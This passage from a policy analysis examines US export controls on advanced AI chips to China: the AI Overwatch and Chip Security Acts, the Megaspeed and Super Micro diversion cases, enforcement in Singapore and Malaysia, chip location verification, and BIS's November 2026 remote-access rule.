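The shift toward intermediaries is only partial. The license requirement for advanced chips going to China never lapsed, and BIS still presumes denial for chips more powerful than the H200, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line. In June 2026, during the truce, the Defense Department named Alibaba and the carmaker BYD as "Chinese military companies" (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). The designation mainly limits their business with the Pentagon and doesn't stop American companies from selling to them, so it put pressure on them with fairly little disruption to trade.

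BIS then listed Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, on the same day as Megaspeed. This may be the first time BIS has listed any part of Alibaba, and the administration had earlier backed away from restricting the company's cloud business, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. BIS cited a significant risk that Apex was or could become involved in chip smuggling. Alibaba called the listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted controlled chips.

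Apex is a borderline case because it is Chinese-owned but works in a third country. Listing it does not directly affect its parent, Alibaba. Even if the affiliates rule returns, it will extend restrictions from a listed owner to the companies it owns, not from a subsidiary to its parent. BIS could have restricted much more of the group by listing Alibaba itself, but it chose not to. That choice fits the fear of retaliation better than the other explanations.

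### The AI Overwatch Act

Many members of Congress think export controls should not be part of trade talks. In September 2026, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused Trump of being the first president to negotiate away export controls. A White House spokesman replied that the administration had the most rigorous export controls in modern history and that Democrats had done nothing while technology went abroad under Biden.

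The main response in Congress is the AI Overwatch Act. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted Congress to review chip sales much as it reviews large arms sales. Under his bill as introduced, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip licenses for China and other countries of concern. Congress could then block a license by joint resolution. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

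Congress would rarely be able to use this power to stop a sale the president wanted, because the president can veto a joint resolution and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. But Congress would at least learn of each proposed sale in advance through the notices.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post describing the bill as an attempt to limit the president's authority. The bill would let Congress block licenses but not grant them, yet the activist Laura Loomer warned that a Democratic House could use it to approve sales to China. Mast dismissed the criticism as Nvidia's lobbying points.

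The Senate version, sponsored by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren, gives the president less discretion. According to Eastland, it would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwells to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Trump says he opposes such sales, so the ban might change little at first, but it would stop him from offering Blackwells in a future trade deal. H200 sales could apparently continue under BIS's case-by-case review.

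The bill would also try to prevent Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centers. The Korea Times reported that the White House added provisions on remote access, although it had not endorsed the bill. This suggests that the administration was more comfortable with limits on third countries than with limits on its own freedom to sell to China.

Nvidia and AMD lobbied against the bill's provisions and asked the administration to help remove them, according to a Politico report described in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. They argued that broad restrictions would push China to develop its own chips faster and would shut American companies out of its market. Both companies have an obvious interest in making this argument, and it is weakened by the fact that China bought few H200 chips even when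 it could.

Supporters in Congress hope to pass the AI Overwatch Act as part of the annual defense bill, which has become law every year for about half a century. A similar attempt failed in 2025, when Nvidia and the White House got negotiators to drop the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers of AI chips ahead of Chinese ones. In 2026 the Senate's version of the defense bill included the AI Overwatch Act, but the version the House passed had nothing comparable. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat who expects to become House speaker in January, called for the final bill to include the restrictions.

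On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve adding the act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act to the final defense bill. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track or inventory advanced chips sent abroad. Negotiators had made few changes, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg. It isn't clear whether the final text keeps Mast's 30-day review. As of December 4, negotiators expected to release the bill within days, and both chambers still had to pass it.

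The act would not determine whether the affiliates rule returns on January 10 or whether BIS lists DeepSeek. The administration can still bargain over both, and Xi is due to attend the G20 summit in Miami in December.

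## Megaspeed and the smuggling cases: chips sent on through Southeast Asia

Until November 2026, a company in Singapore or Malaysia could usually buy Nvidia's best chips without a US license, unless it had a Chinese parent company. If it then sent the chips on to China, the American seller had already been paid and usually could not see what was in the buyer's warehouse.

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that BIS put on the Entity List that month, bought more Nvidia chips than anyone else in Southeast Asia. US officials have been investigating since 2024 whether some of those chips went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and by early December 2026 no government had reported charges against it.

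### Who owned Megaspeed, and who paid

Megaspeed was registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* (Shilov) identifies its parent as 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. In March 2023 Megaspeed took its present name, and a company owned by Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, took it over. That November Huang's company sold it to Swiftdata, a new Singapore firm. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the sole director of both firms. When reporters visited Swiftdata's registered address three years later, they found an interior design firm.

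Nvidia certified Megaspeed as an official cloud partner four days after the sale to Swiftdata, according to The Business Times' timeline of the case, *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* Under the headquarters test, Nvidia would have needed a license to supply Megaspeed anywhere in the world if 7Road had still owned it. Nvidia said in October 2025 that its own inquiry had found that Megaspeed had an owner based outside China and no Chinese shareholders. Even if that is right, much of Megaspeed's money came from China.

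Megaspeed's money came from Alibaba. In January 2024 Megaspeed agreed to rent computing power to an Alibaba unit, which US rules then allowed. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* cites a person familiar with the matter, who told Reuters that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies and took some of their assets as security. The person said such prepayments are common in the data center business. Corporate records described in The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* show that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company in Megaspeed's group, pledged equipment to Apex in June 2024. Megaspeed's subsidiaries began importing Nvidia chips the same month.

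By November 2025 the group had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures that Liang cites. Earlier reports put the total at about $2 billion, but they covered a shorter period.

### Chips that stayed in their boxes

A BIS official visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia in September 2024 because the size of its purchases had raised suspicions. Some of the Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, and officials worried that Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of a New York Times investigation.

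In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. On June 24, BIS agents and Singaporean police checked Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the US agencies describe as its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took over what had become a criminal investigation, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), which summarizes a joint statement by the two departments.

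Nvidia also put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, but did not make the decision public. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), later testified that Megaspeed's staff had seemed not to want visitors from Nvidia to look inside some boxes. In October, Nvidia said it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted its products, and that the US government had not asked it to restrict Megaspeed.

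The ban did not stop the chips. In November 2025 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported 17,544 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from a company that assembles Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, indicated in testimony that Nvidia might not have told such companies about the ban. The shipments were of GB300s, which have a TPP of at least 40,000 each:

17,544 × 40,000 ≈ 702 million TPP

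That equals about 44,000 H100s. In one month, a company that Nvidia had decided not to supply received almost as much computing power as the AI Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap would have allowed a country over three years.

Bloomberg compared trade records from Malaysia and Indonesia with what Nvidia had told the US government, and found that Megaspeed's subsidiaries had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia had seen in Megaspeed's data centers. Nvidia then went to separate warehouses and found some of the missing boards, but an Nvidia official would not say how many were there or when Megaspeed would use them. The boards had arrived more than six months earlier. Data centers often open late, so stored chips are not proof of smuggling, but AI chips lose value quickly and a cloud company earns no revenue from them while they are in storage.

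The most serious public evidence concerns a data center project in Shanghai linked to Alice Huang. In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a picture of its largest data center, and the picture matched the Shanghai project. Bloomberg later reported, based on filings with Chinese regulators, that companies linked to Huang and Megaspeed had installed smuggled Nvidia chips there. If the report is right, restricted chips reached a site that Megaspeed had presented as its own. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the chips came from Megaspeed's shipments and that the people who sent them knew that doing so was illegal.

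### The listing of November 23

Megaspeed became a political problem in November 2026. Lawmakers and the treasury secretary demanded to know why the Commerce Department had not listed the company.

BIS filed the listing on November 23, about 26 months after its first visit to the Malaysian data center. The listing covers Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, Apex and four other companies, and BIS will review applications for licenses to supply them with a presumption of denial. The rule took effect as soon as the government opened it to public inspection, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

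BIS cited only a "significant risk" of diversion for all seven companies, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* points out that the rule described no specific violation by Apex. Alibaba has promised to use "all legal avenues" against the listing. MSFusion, another of the listed companies, had denied a week earlier that Megaspeed owned any part of it.

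BIS also seems to have been unsure where one of the companies was based. It put three under Malaysia, but the Malaysian government says only two are Malaysian. The third may be PT Megaspeed International, since "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company.

Experts disagree about how much the listing adds. BIS left out the footnote that would have applied a special version of the foreign direct product rule to the seven companies. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argues that the listing will therefore have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that the presumption of denial still applies to advanced AI chips, because they already fall under US jurisdiction wherever they are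 made. That seems right, so the omission matters more for weaker chips made abroad, which Megaspeed may still be able to buy freely.

Megaspeed's landlords reacted quickest. DayOne, a Singapore-based data center company, began telling its lenders the next day that it would end a contract under which Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts of capacity, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*. That could power about 9,000 GB300s, before allowing for cooling. DayOne hopes to sell shares in the United States in 2027, and people familiar with its plans said it had to cut its links with Megaspeed to win back investors. Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February 2026, after learning of the US investigation. American banks then tightened the terms of their loans to Bridge. The landlords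 could drop Megaspeed without proof of smuggling, because they only had to decide that it was worth less to them than their access to American money and chips.

### The cases that reached court

The joint statement says that US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into the smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. The largest publicly known case involves servers from an American manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice announced charges against Wally Liaw, Super Micro's co-founder; Steven Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. Prosecutors did not charge the company, which has cut ties with all three.

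According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and the men conspired to send them on to China without licenses. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Exporters expected to need licenses under the AI Diffusion Rule soon after, and Megaspeed also increased its purchases in those weeks. Many honest buyers had the same reason to hurry, which would have made unusual orders harder to spot.

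The indictment says Sun and another broker prepared for a Commerce Department inspection by filling a warehouse with thousands of nonworking servers that carried labels from the real ones, which had already gone to China. Sun also made false statements to the inspecting officer, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. In October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and obstructing justice. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty and has a trial date of November 2, and that Chang is a fugitive. It also reports that the intermediary was in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

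In a smaller case in Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. The local US attorney called it the first conviction for diverting AI chips. The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas' *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* says Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, helped by more than $50 million in transfers from China. They bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and sent them through Singapore and Malaysia under false descriptions. Prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*.

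In the same operation, prosecutors charged two more men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, over separate schemes. Agents seized more than $30 million of equipment from warehouses in New Jersey, where an undercover agent had watched workers replace Nvidia's labels with labels for a made-up brand.

American agents could act quickly in the Texas and New Jersey cases because the chips were in American warehouses and the money had passed through American accounts. Agents stopped one of Hsu's shipments in Atlanta in February 2025, while the scheme was still running. In Megaspeed's case, the buyer, the warehouses, the customs records and most of the witnesses are in Asia.

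### Why enforcement comes late

Much of a diversion scheme looks like ordinary business. A Singapore company can buy servers, move them to Malaysia, store them and rent them to a Chinese customer, all of which was legal until November 2026. The crime is the final shipment to China, which the American supplier doesn't handle and US customs officers never see.

Shell companies make it hard to connect that shipment to the first buyer. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney describing Hao Global as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources", yet it could pay a supplier for tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips. Treasury Secretary Bessent has accused Nvidia of selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to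 Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed is a harder case because it had real data centers, a large customer and a certificate from Nvidia.

BIS has few people to check where exported chips end up. Its budget was about $191 million in fiscal 2025, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. That is less than a third of the value of the November 2025 GB300 shipments that included Megaspeed's chips. BIS stations roughly a dozen export control officers abroad, and in 2025 one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. These officers are responsible for every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. They also depend on cooperation, and even the June 2025 check at Megaspeed was voluntary.

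An inspection shows only what is in the building that day. In the Super Micro case, an officer who compared serial numbers with the paperwork would have found that they matched. Nvidia's visits to the data centers had the same weakness. The company repeatedly said that Megaspeed's chips were where they should be, but it had apparently not compared the number of chips on site with the number imported.

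BIS lists companies one at a time, and the people behind a listed company can move to a new one. The delay before BIS lists the new company matters because listings make enforcement easier. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that six of the first seven export enforcement actions of 2026 were for violations involving listed companies. A supplier that ships to a listed company without a license breaks the rules regardless of what it knew. If the buyer isn't listed, investigators usually have to prove what the supplier knew.

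The trade truce explains part of the delay in listing Megaspeed, since BIS added no one to the list for over a year. It can't explain the year before that, when BIS was still listing companies and already suspected Megaspeed. Investigators may not have wanted to alert the company before they had a criminal case. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the matter. In the summer of 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Teter, called the head of BIS, Kessler, to ask whether BIS was involved in Singapore's action against Alice Huang. The call alone doesn't show that Nvidia slowed anything down.

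### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its police can act if someone lies to a supplier or customs, so they treat suspected chip diversion as fraud. On February 26, 2025, after an anonymous tip, officers raided 22 locations. The next day prosecutors charged three men with deceiving suppliers about who would use the servers, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. By July 2026 Singapore had charged four individuals and companies in all. In April 2025 its trade ministry and customs service advised companies to take active steps to comply with other countries' chip controls, according to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*.

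The police began investigating Megaspeed in the same month as the raids. The companies under investigation had sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere. Singapore could check its own declarations, but the supplier's records were in the United States and the later customs records were in Malaysia. Officials asked Washington several times for help getting information from Super Micro but received little, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences relating to*.

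In February 2026 the police concluded they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense relating to the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role at Megaspeed, returned her passport and barred her from coming back to Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in the country since it began.

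The two governments also seem to have shared little at the start. Singapore says it first learned of US interest in Megaspeed on the day of the June 2025 check, but The New York Times reported that US officials had raised concerns with Singapore and Malaysia after the September 2024 visit. Perhaps the warning went to a different part of the Singapore government or did not name the company clearly. Police in Singapore and investigators in Washington examined the same company for months without combining their evidence.

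### Malaysia's permits and late inquiry

Malaysia had more of the chips and moved more slowly. In early July 2025 it pressed Washington over a draft rule that would have required licenses for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand, and the Trump administration shelved the rule. On July 14 Malaysia introduced its own control, which requires a Malaysian permit and at least 30 days' notice to the authorities before anyone exports or transships advanced AI chips of American origin.

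The permit requirement gives Malaysian customs officers a legal reason to stop a shipment, which Singapore's fraud law does not provide as directly. But a smuggler who describes the servers as something else won't apply for a permit. The requirement also came too late for much of Megaspeed's trade. Speedmatrix had reportedly received more than 200 shipments of restricted technology between June 2024 and June 2025 (Chuah, 2026, *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*).

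Malaysia had still not opened an investigation on November 10, 2026, according to Chuah's headline. Three days later, the trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether the companies had reexported any chips, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports. Megaspeed had earlier cited checks by the ministry in its defense, but the ministry now said it had never cleared either company, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

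After the US listing, Malaysia promised to tell data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve the listed companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That goes further than the Entity List, which restricts supplies to a company but doesn't require data centers to stop hosting it. Malaysia has reason to move carefully, because data centers and cloud services made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, and Chinese companies are among their largest customers. But it also needs American chips for those data centers, which probably explains why its second finance minister said "we will comply" within a week of the new US license requirement.

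### Asking a chip where it is

Some members of Congress want the chips themselves to provide the evidence that inspectors can't get. The best-known method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

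The delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose Megaspeed says a chip is in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from it in 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. It can't be in China, because even Hainan, the southernmost province, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip is probably much closer than 600 kilometers, since signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and the chip takes time to respond.

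A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, because a smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed one up. If the smuggler leaves a device in Johor to forward the server's request to a chip in Shanghai, the extra distance delays the reply. A slow reply proves little, because a poor connection can also cause a delay. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometers away, a range that includes Shanghai, but it could also be in Johor with a poor connection. The server can send another request, or servers in other cities can help narrow down the location.

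The results are usually good enough to identify a country or region, but not a building. They would easily distinguish Malaysia from China. In northern Vietnam, where data centers could be within 200 kilometers of the Chinese border, the check would need a nearby server and a very fast reply. The method also depends on keeping the secret key inside the chip, since anyone who copied the key could answer from somewhere else.

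Chips that are switched off or disconnected can't respond to a location check. Megaspeed's boxed hardware would therefore have stood out, though the check would not have shown whether the boxes were in Malaysia. The nonworking servers in the Super Micro case would also have failed, however convincing their labels were. A missing response is useful only if someone investigates it, and a seller with a million chips abroad would have many innocent failures to investigate.

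A location check also can't identify the user. If an Alibaba office in Hangzhou rents a chip in Johor, the check will correctly show that the chip is in Johor.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have a way to verify their location before they are exported or moved within or between foreign countries. It does not specify a technique. A company with an export license would have to tell BIS promptly if it got credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The Commerce and Defense Departments would also study whether to require more security features later.

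The version for the defense bill would apparently also accept an inventory, which might mean regular counts at the data center instead of signals from the chip. Counts would be easier to introduce but would bring back the problem of the staged warehouse. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* that President Trump would have to sign almost anything attached to the defense bill because he wants the military spending in it.

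Nvidia's main objection is about security. In August 2025 it argued that building remote controls into chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way in, and that customers would stop trusting American hardware. Chinese regulators had summoned the company days earlier to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, so it had reason to worry about losing customers. But the argument is much stronger against a "kill switch", which could shut a chip down remotely, than against a timing check. Cotton's bill requires only the timing check, though its study of further features could lead to more requirements.

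The 180-day deadline is a more practical problem, because chipmakers plan their hardware years ahead. It would leave time only for software or security features the chips already have. Owners can remove or block software more easily than hardware, and those whose chips are already abroad would have little reason to install it.

Nvidia has since shown that at least basic location checks are possible. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The software would be available first for Blackwell chips. Customers can choose whether to install it, so it mainly helps honest companies keep track of their own equipment.

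The duty to report might change suppliers' behavior sooner than the technology does. But it would not have applied to most sales to Megaspeed. It covers only companies with a license or other authorization, which chips for Malaysia did not need at the time but have generally needed since November 2026.

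## Renting Nvidia chips abroad: the remote access rule of November 2026

A Malaysian company that ships Nvidia chips to Shanghai without a license breaks US export law. If it instead keeps the chips in Johor and lets a company in Shanghai use them over the internet, that company gets the same computing power and no chip crosses a border. Until November 2026, most lawyers and data center operators thought such remote access was legal. BIS then began requiring licenses for all but fairly small remote access arrangements, and claimed that some arrangements had been illegal since 2023.

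### Why renting seemed legal

BIS (2009), a reply to a letter from October 2008, advised that selling computing capacity over the internet was a service outside its regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A provider might need a license to send a customer software or manuals, but it didn't need one for the computing itself or have to ask about the customer's nationality. The main exception was for a provider that knew its service would directly help someone develop missiles or chemical or biological weapons. BIS restated this position in a later opinion on cloud software, and the cloud industry built its compliance systems around it.

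The headquarters test of October 2023 made the rules on renting less clear. It required a license to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. But as the National Law Review notes, BIS did not say whether this covered chips that a Chinese company only rented from another owner.

In May 2025 BIS told suppliers to treat the training of AI models for Chinese companies as a red flag for weapons or military intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS could add a foreign company to the Entity List for training models capable of supporting such uses. Ordinary commercial rentals still didn't need a license, and a year later the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research organization, called them "perfectly legal", even in data centers inside the United States.

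### Chinese tenants in Indonesia and Malaysia

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, got access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia under a contract worth up to $100 million, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The chips came in 32 GB200 systems, each a rack of 72 connected chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The Indonesian operator bought the systems only after finding its Chinese customer. INF Tech would have needed a license to buy the same racks itself, even for use in Indonesia, and BIS would probably have refused.

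The largest known arrangements are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. DayOne, which later dropped Megaspeed's subsidiary as a tenant, runs the two biggest sites there. It earns 69 percent of its revenue from one technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* infers that this is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The inference is reasonable, since ByteDance has also raised a loan for data centers in Southeast Asia. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion of the loan, or 64 percent, according to the investment bank Natixis in The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026).

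ByteDance and Alibaba also tried to buy chips for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. They applied for licenses for 1.12 million H200s, but BIS returned the applications without a decision. Renting gave Chinese companies much of what they couldn't buy. Carnegie found that many had reserved capacity for five to seven years, which is probably most of a chip's useful life. ChinaTalk estimated that chips rented abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026.

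The Kimi K3 model seems to have led Washington to act sooner. The White House believes that the Chinese company Moonshot trained it on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* cites a report that the model was one of the main reasons officials were drafting a rule that summer.

### Where the line falls

Since November 19, 2026, a supplier has needed a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any data center outside the United States if it knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country. A company counts as based in one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. No license exceptions apply. BIS reviews applications case by case and has not published the factors it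 will consider.

The National Law Review converted the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

INF Tech's 32 racks come to about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold.

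Suppose an operator in Johor owns 20 GB200 racks and rents four of them to a company in Shenzhen:

4 × 2,592,000 = 10,368,000 TPP

The operator is under the line. If the tenant takes one more rack, the total rises above it:

5 × 2,592,000 = 12,960,000 TPP

The operator now needs a license, even though the fifth rack was already in the building, because BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer. The company holding the chips must get the license, even if it had no part in importing them.

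Putting the fifth rack in another building might not help, because BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over a network and work as a single system. If the operator rented three racks to one Chinese company and two to another, it would be over the threshold under WilmerHale's description of the rule, which counts all the restricted companies at a site together. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to keep a separate count for each group of related customers. BIS may need to clarify which is right.

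A second test comes from the headquarters rule of 2023. BIS now interprets that rule as requiring a license when a restricted company is the main remote user of a data center, with more than half of its computing power. An operator can pass one test and fail the other:

| GB200 racks at the site | Racks rented to a Chinese company | 12 million TPP test | Majority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | Under | Under (20 percent) |
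| 20 | 5 | Over | Under (25 percent) |
| 6 | 4 | Under | Over (67 percent) |

Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data center operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. That condition resembles the majority test, but an operator can meet it and still be well over the new threshold. An operator with 20 racks, for example, could rent nine to Chinese companies, which is almost twice the limit.

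### Checking the customer's customers

A chip supplier usually knows which data center is buying its chips, but not who rents them afterward. The rule therefore requires the data center to find out whether people or companies in China or the other restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. The supplier must then get enough information about those checks to show BIS that it had no reason to suspect a forbidden use.

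If the data center can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping, or BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a violation. Clean paperwork protects a seller much less than it used to. For example, if a Johor operator says confidentiality agreements prevent it from naming its tenants, a Taiwanese server maker can't simply accept that.

The checks extend to customers acting for someone else. If a Singapore company rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Beijing, the computing power counts as the client's. It also counts if the Singapore company provides models to a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight. That could cover a lot of ordinary business, since many AI developers outside China have some Chinese customers.

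Suppliers that ship without a license must also warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the recipient would have to get that license itself. Building American chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the rule, because the de minimis allowance no longer applies when someone in the supply chain knows of a forbidden use.

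BIS expects the rule to add about a hundred license applications a year. That is few for a worldwide rule, so the bureau may be assuming that most operators will turn away large Chinese tenants rather than apply.

### Video feeds and existing contracts

A Chinese company can still rent any amount of computing power for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that picks the next video on a social media app or suggests products in an online shop. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The system may only rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, so a chatbot or video generator doesn't qualify. The supplier must also report to BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks were done.

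This exemption could be large. ByteDance is probably the biggest tenant in Johor, and its main business is recommending videos. The chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and a landlord can't easily tell which the tenant is doing. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, warned that a broad reading could make the exemption "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through", as quoted by ChinaTalk. BIS can answer that a cluster used for both purposes loses the exemption, but it would need detailed records of what the tenant ran to catch one.

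Data centers that already provided more than the threshold when the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS is threatening to withhold future chip shipments, but it has not ordered any operator to cut off a Chinese customer. The threat should worry operators that plan to expand more than those that plan to keep running the chips they have.

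Katten points out that the rule contradicts itself on recommender systems. The regulation exempts them, but BIS says in its introduction that data centers serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a license. An operator with a large video company as a tenant can't be sure which applies.

### Licenses for five countries

The same rule requires a license for advanced AI chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of the customer or intended use. A Malaysian bank that wants a few H100 servers for its own staff now generally needs a license. BIS will consider national security, the strength of each country's export controls and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

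This requirement mainly addresses smuggling of the kind suspected at Megaspeed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington research organization, said the four Southeast Asian countries were known hubs for chips bound for China or rented to Chinese AI companies. He called Brazil the outlier in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. He suggested that BIS was concerned about Brazil's growing computing capacity and looser rules on disclosing who runs a business, but said he didn't follow the country closely.

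Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but the supplier must send BIS a monthly report listing the companies involved and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Microsoft therefore doesn't have to wait for a license to bring chips into Johor, as a Malaysian competitor does.

The data center control also applies to American companies. Oracle, for example, would need a license to rent a large cluster in Indonesia to a Chinese company. In early November, before the rule appeared, Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese internet company Tencent because US officials had raised concerns.

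The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatened host governments. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, require more licenses or lower its standing in the export control system. The United States may also put companies involved in the evasion on the Entity List. The threat of import restrictions gives Washington leverage even over governments that care little about AI chips, if their countries sell a lot to American consumers.

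### Does BIS have the authority?

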